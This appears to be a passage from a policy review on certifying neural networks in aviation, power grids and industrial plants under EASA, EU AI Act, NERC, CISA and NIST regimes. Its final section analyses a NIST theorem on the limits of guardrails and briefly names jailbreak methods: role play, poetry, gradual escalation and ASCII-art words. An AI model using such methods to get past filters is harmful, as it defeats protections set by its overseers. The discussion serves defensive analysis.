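On 10 November 2025, EASA published NPA 2025-07, its first formal proposal on AI, with detailed specifications for trustworthy AI in aviation. EASA (2026) describes these specifications as a response to the EU AI Act. Bailey (2025) reports that EASA planned a second proposal for 2026 to carry this general framework into the rules for each area of aviation. In September 2026, Ryan (2026) still described the agency as moving towards such requirements.

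In June 2026, EASA also proposed Issue 3 of its concept paper, with comments due by 12 August. The draft extends the guidance to reinforcement learning, symbolic AI and Level 3 systems, which can operate with no person present. Proofs are more valuable for Level 3 systems because nobody may be there to correct a mistake, but they are also harder to get because they have to cover the closed loop.

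EASA also funded research on the methods. Its MLEAP project, run by Airbus Protect, the French testing laboratory LNE and the company Numalis, studied topics including the robustness of models and learning algorithms. EASA intends to use the findings in its rulemaking.

In a paper for a conference of aviation authorities in September 2026, EASA suggests questions for regulators to ask applicants, including how they verified that the model generalises and is robust, and whether the evidence covers normal, abnormal and edge-case conditions. The paper mentions robustness testing but not formal proof.

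It also contains a principle that applies indirectly to verifiers. An AI-based tool may not need its own approval if someone independently and fully checks its output, but it does if people rely on the output unchecked. A verifier is not an AI tool, but the same reasoning would favour one that produces proof certificates. The applicant could then concentrate on showing that the small program that checks the certificates is correct, rather than the whole verifier.

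Industry is writing a companion document, called ED-324 in Europe and ARP6983 in the United States, through the standards bodies EUROCAE and SAE International. Cofer's outline of an early draft has four stages: train the network, verify it, implement it, and show that the implementation preserves the verified properties. The verification stage covers inputs between the training points, small disturbances around those points, and inputs near the edge of the domain.

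The document has taken longer than planned. Unmanned Airspace's *EUROCAE, SAE finalize draft standards for AI-based aeronautical products' development and certification* reports that the two organizations put a seventh draft out for public comment. Slides from August 2025 on SAE International and EUROCAE's *ARP6983 / ED-324* (2025) gave June 2026 as the target for publication. Kirov (2026) still called it a standard in development in the conference talk *Assurance of Machine Learning in Aviation*. EUROCAE's *WG-114* page lists June 2027 as the target for the supporting information. Once the document is published, companies will have to follow it only if a regulator or a contract requires it.

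### The EU AI Act

The EU AI Act, Regulation 2024/1689, directly imposes duties for ground infrastructure but applies to aviation only indirectly. Article 108 amends the EU's basic aviation law so that future aviation rules take the Act's requirements into account.

Annex III of the EU AI Act lists the uses that generally make an AI system high-risk. They include use as a safety component in the management and operation of critical digital infrastructure and road traffic, and in the supply of water, gas, heating and electricity. A component counts as a safety component if it has a safety function or if its failure endangers people or property.

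It is unclear which neural networks used in grids this covers. The Act's introductory recitals, which guide its interpretation, describe a narrower group of components that directly protect infrastructure or people but that the infrastructure does not need in order to function, such as systems that monitor water pressure. A network that screens for insecure operating points may fit that description. One that sets generator output fits it less well, because a grid cannot function without generator settings, even though a bad setting could overload a line. The Act also exempts some systems that only prepare a human decision and pose no significant risk, and the supplier of a screening network might try to use this exemption.

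Article 15 of the EU AI Act requires providers to design high-risk systems that reach an appropriate level of accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity and perform consistently throughout their life. The systems must be as resilient as possible to errors, faults and inconsistencies, and providers may use backup or fail-safe plans to achieve this. Where appropriate, providers must also take measures against attacks, including adversarial examples.

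Article 15 does not require a formal proof or set a figure for what counts as appropriate, so a regulator would have no number in the Act to compare with a certified upper bound like those of Giraud, Nellikkath and colleagues.

The EU AI Act's testing rules suit statistical evidence better than proofs. Article 9 requires providers to test a system against metrics and probabilistic thresholds they have defined in advance. A proof could be part of the evidence, but so could a failure rate from a large sample, even though sampling badly underestimated the worst cases in the power grid studies.

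For the infrastructure uses in Annex III, the provider also assesses its own compliance. No outside body has to approve the system before it goes on sale, though authorities can ask for the technical documentation later. The provider and its customers therefore mostly decide whether to pay for a proof.

### Later dates and missing standards

The Act entered into force on 1 August 2024, and its rules for the systems in Annex III were due to apply from 2 August 2026. The European Commission (2025) then proposed amendments that would tie the start of the high-risk rules to the availability of standards and other support, with a final deadline in case these were late. The proposal was part of a wider effort to reduce the burden of regulation.

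In 2026, the EU's legislators settled on fixed dates for when the rules take effect. The rules for the uses in Annex III, including infrastructure, now apply from 2 December 2027. The rules for AI in products under existing EU safety laws, such as lifts and machinery, apply from 2 August 2028. So as of December 2026, no grid or water company has a duty under Article 15 yet.

The late standards are supposed to turn phrases such as "appropriate level" into requirements an engineer can check. Once the Commission has listed a harmonised standard in the EU's Official Journal, a provider that follows it can presume it complies with the matching part of the Act. The European standards bodies CEN and CENELEC missed their original deadline in 2025. The first of the planned standards reached public consultation that October, but it covered quality management rather than robustness.

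ISO/IEC 24029 does not provide this presumption by itself. If a European standard on robustness adopted its approach, suppliers would have a good reason to state the input region and the expected output for every claim. They would have to prove the claim formally only if the European standard required it.

### Power grids and industrial plants

North American grid operators already have binding rules, though these make no special provision for neural networks. NERC, which writes the reliability standards, requires transmission operators to assess the state of the grid at least every 30 minutes, including what would happen if a component were lost. Operators also need a procedure for judging the quality of the analysis they use and dealing with problems in it.

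A neural network that screened outages for such an assessment would have to fit into this procedure. An operator could show how far to trust the network's answers with a proof, or by comparing them with conventional calculations. NERC has also published a white paper on AI in real-time operations, which can advise operators but adds no requirement that NERC could enforce.

The December 2025 guidance on AI in operational technology from CISA and its partners is also voluntary. The agencies advise owners to understand the particular risks of AI, consider whether they need it, set up governance and testing, and keep people in charge with fail-safe mechanisms. They also warn against letting language models make safety decisions in a plant. The evidence they describe comes from tests, monitoring and suppliers rather than formal proofs.

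This emphasis makes sense for most plants, because their owners are most likely to face problems that a proof doesn't cover, such as a supplier's hidden software update or an operator who trusts a recommendation too much. A fail-safe mechanism can limit the damage from these problems if it acts in time.

No operator of a grid, waterworks or pipeline appears to have published a formal proof about a neural network it has in service. The closest example is CERN's work on its cooling-tower network. The published proofs for power grids concern test grids.

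The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) also offers voluntary guidance. Its 2025 catalogue of attacks on AI systems lists formal verification as a defence against adversarial examples, but notes that it takes a lot of computation, scales poorly and supports only some kinds of network operation.

| Regime | Binding? | Evidence | Place of formal methods |
|---|---|---|---|
| EASA's concept paper | no; formal rules still in preparation | stability over the whole domain, robustness in adverse conditions, properties preserved after conversion | promising for robustness, an example for checking conversion |
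| ED-324 / ARP6983 | no; in development in 2026 | behaviour between, around and beyond the training points | one possible source of evidence, in Cofer's view |
| EU AI Act | yes, from December 2027 for infrastructure | appropriate robustness, tests against thresholds set in advance, technical documentation | none specified |
| NERC reliability standards | yes, in North America | regular grid assessments and a procedure for judging their quality | none specified |
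| Guidance from CISA and partners | no | tests, monitoring, human oversight, fail-safe mechanisms | none required |
| NIST guidance | no | risk management, attack tests and repeated updates | one defence among several, with limited scale |

None of these texts requires a formal proof. Only the EASA concept paper links formal methods to specific objectives, and it allows applicants to propose another method.

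### NIST's theorem about guardrails

In June 2026, NIST announced a mathematical proof by one of its scientists, Apostol Vassilev. According to Vassilev, there is "no finite set of guardrails that is universally robust against adversarial prompts". A prompt is the text a user gives to a language model, and guardrails are the rules and filters that block forbidden requests.

*Robust AI Security and Alignment* (Vassilev, 2025) adapts Gregory Chaitin's version of Gödel's incompleteness theorem. The proof uses a hypothetical checker, a program that accepts a statement only if it is true and comes with a valid proof. It also uses statements of the form "every program that outputs the prompt $x$ is longer than $n$ bits", where $x$ is a forbidden prompt.

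Only finitely many programs have up to $n$ bits, and each outputs at most one prompt. Infinitely many prompts are forbidden, since anyone can make a forbidden prompt longer by adding harmless text. So for any $n$, the statement is true of infinitely many forbidden prompts.

A program can go through all forbidden prompts and all possible proofs until the checker accepts such a statement, then output the prompt in question. The number $n$ takes up about $\log_2 n$ bits of this program, and the rest has a fixed length. If the fixed part is 10,000 bits and $n$ is a million, the whole program has about 10,020 bits. If it ever stopped, this 10,020-bit program would have output a prompt that supposedly needs more than a million bits. This is a contradiction, so the program never stops, and the checker cannot confirm any of these statements, although infinitely many are true.

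That limits what a checker can prove, but it has little bearing on whether a filter can block a prompt. The unprovable statements are about the length of the programs that can generate a prompt, which a filter does not need. For example, if a policy forbids exactly the prompts that contain the word "bomb", the theorem applies because there are infinitely many of them, but a one-line filter catches them all. A filter that blocks all prompts is also impossible to evade, but it is useless.

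This proof is therefore not enough to support NIST's conclusion that some prompt will always get through. Vassilev's practical examples support it better. Attackers hide requests in role play or poetry, build up to them over a long conversation, or draw the forbidden word as a picture made of characters. Real policies concern the meaning of a text, which nobody can define as exactly as the presence of a word.

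Vassilev also extends the theorem to real systems, which limit the length of prompts. The number of possible prompts is then finite, so a complete list of the ones to block exists in principle, but it would be far too long for anyone to write or check.

The theorem does not apply to proving properties of a fixed ReLU network over a bounded input region. Such a network has only finitely many combinations of active and inactive units, so a complete verifier always finishes eventually. Products of variables, as in the AC power flow equations, do not change this in principle, because the logician Alfred Tarski showed that statements about polynomials over the real numbers are decidable.

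Limits like Gödel's appear when a network runs in a loop for an unlimited time. Hava Siegelmann and Eduardo Sontag showed in the 1990s that such a loop can simulate any computer program, so no method can decide, for every possible loop, whether it will ever reach an unsafe state. A barrier certificate can still prove that a particular controller will never reach one.

NIST recommends constantly searching for new attacks, repeatedly updating the guardrails, and preparing to recover quickly when an attack succeeds. These are sound practices for a language model that advises control-room staff, whether or not one accepts the theorem.
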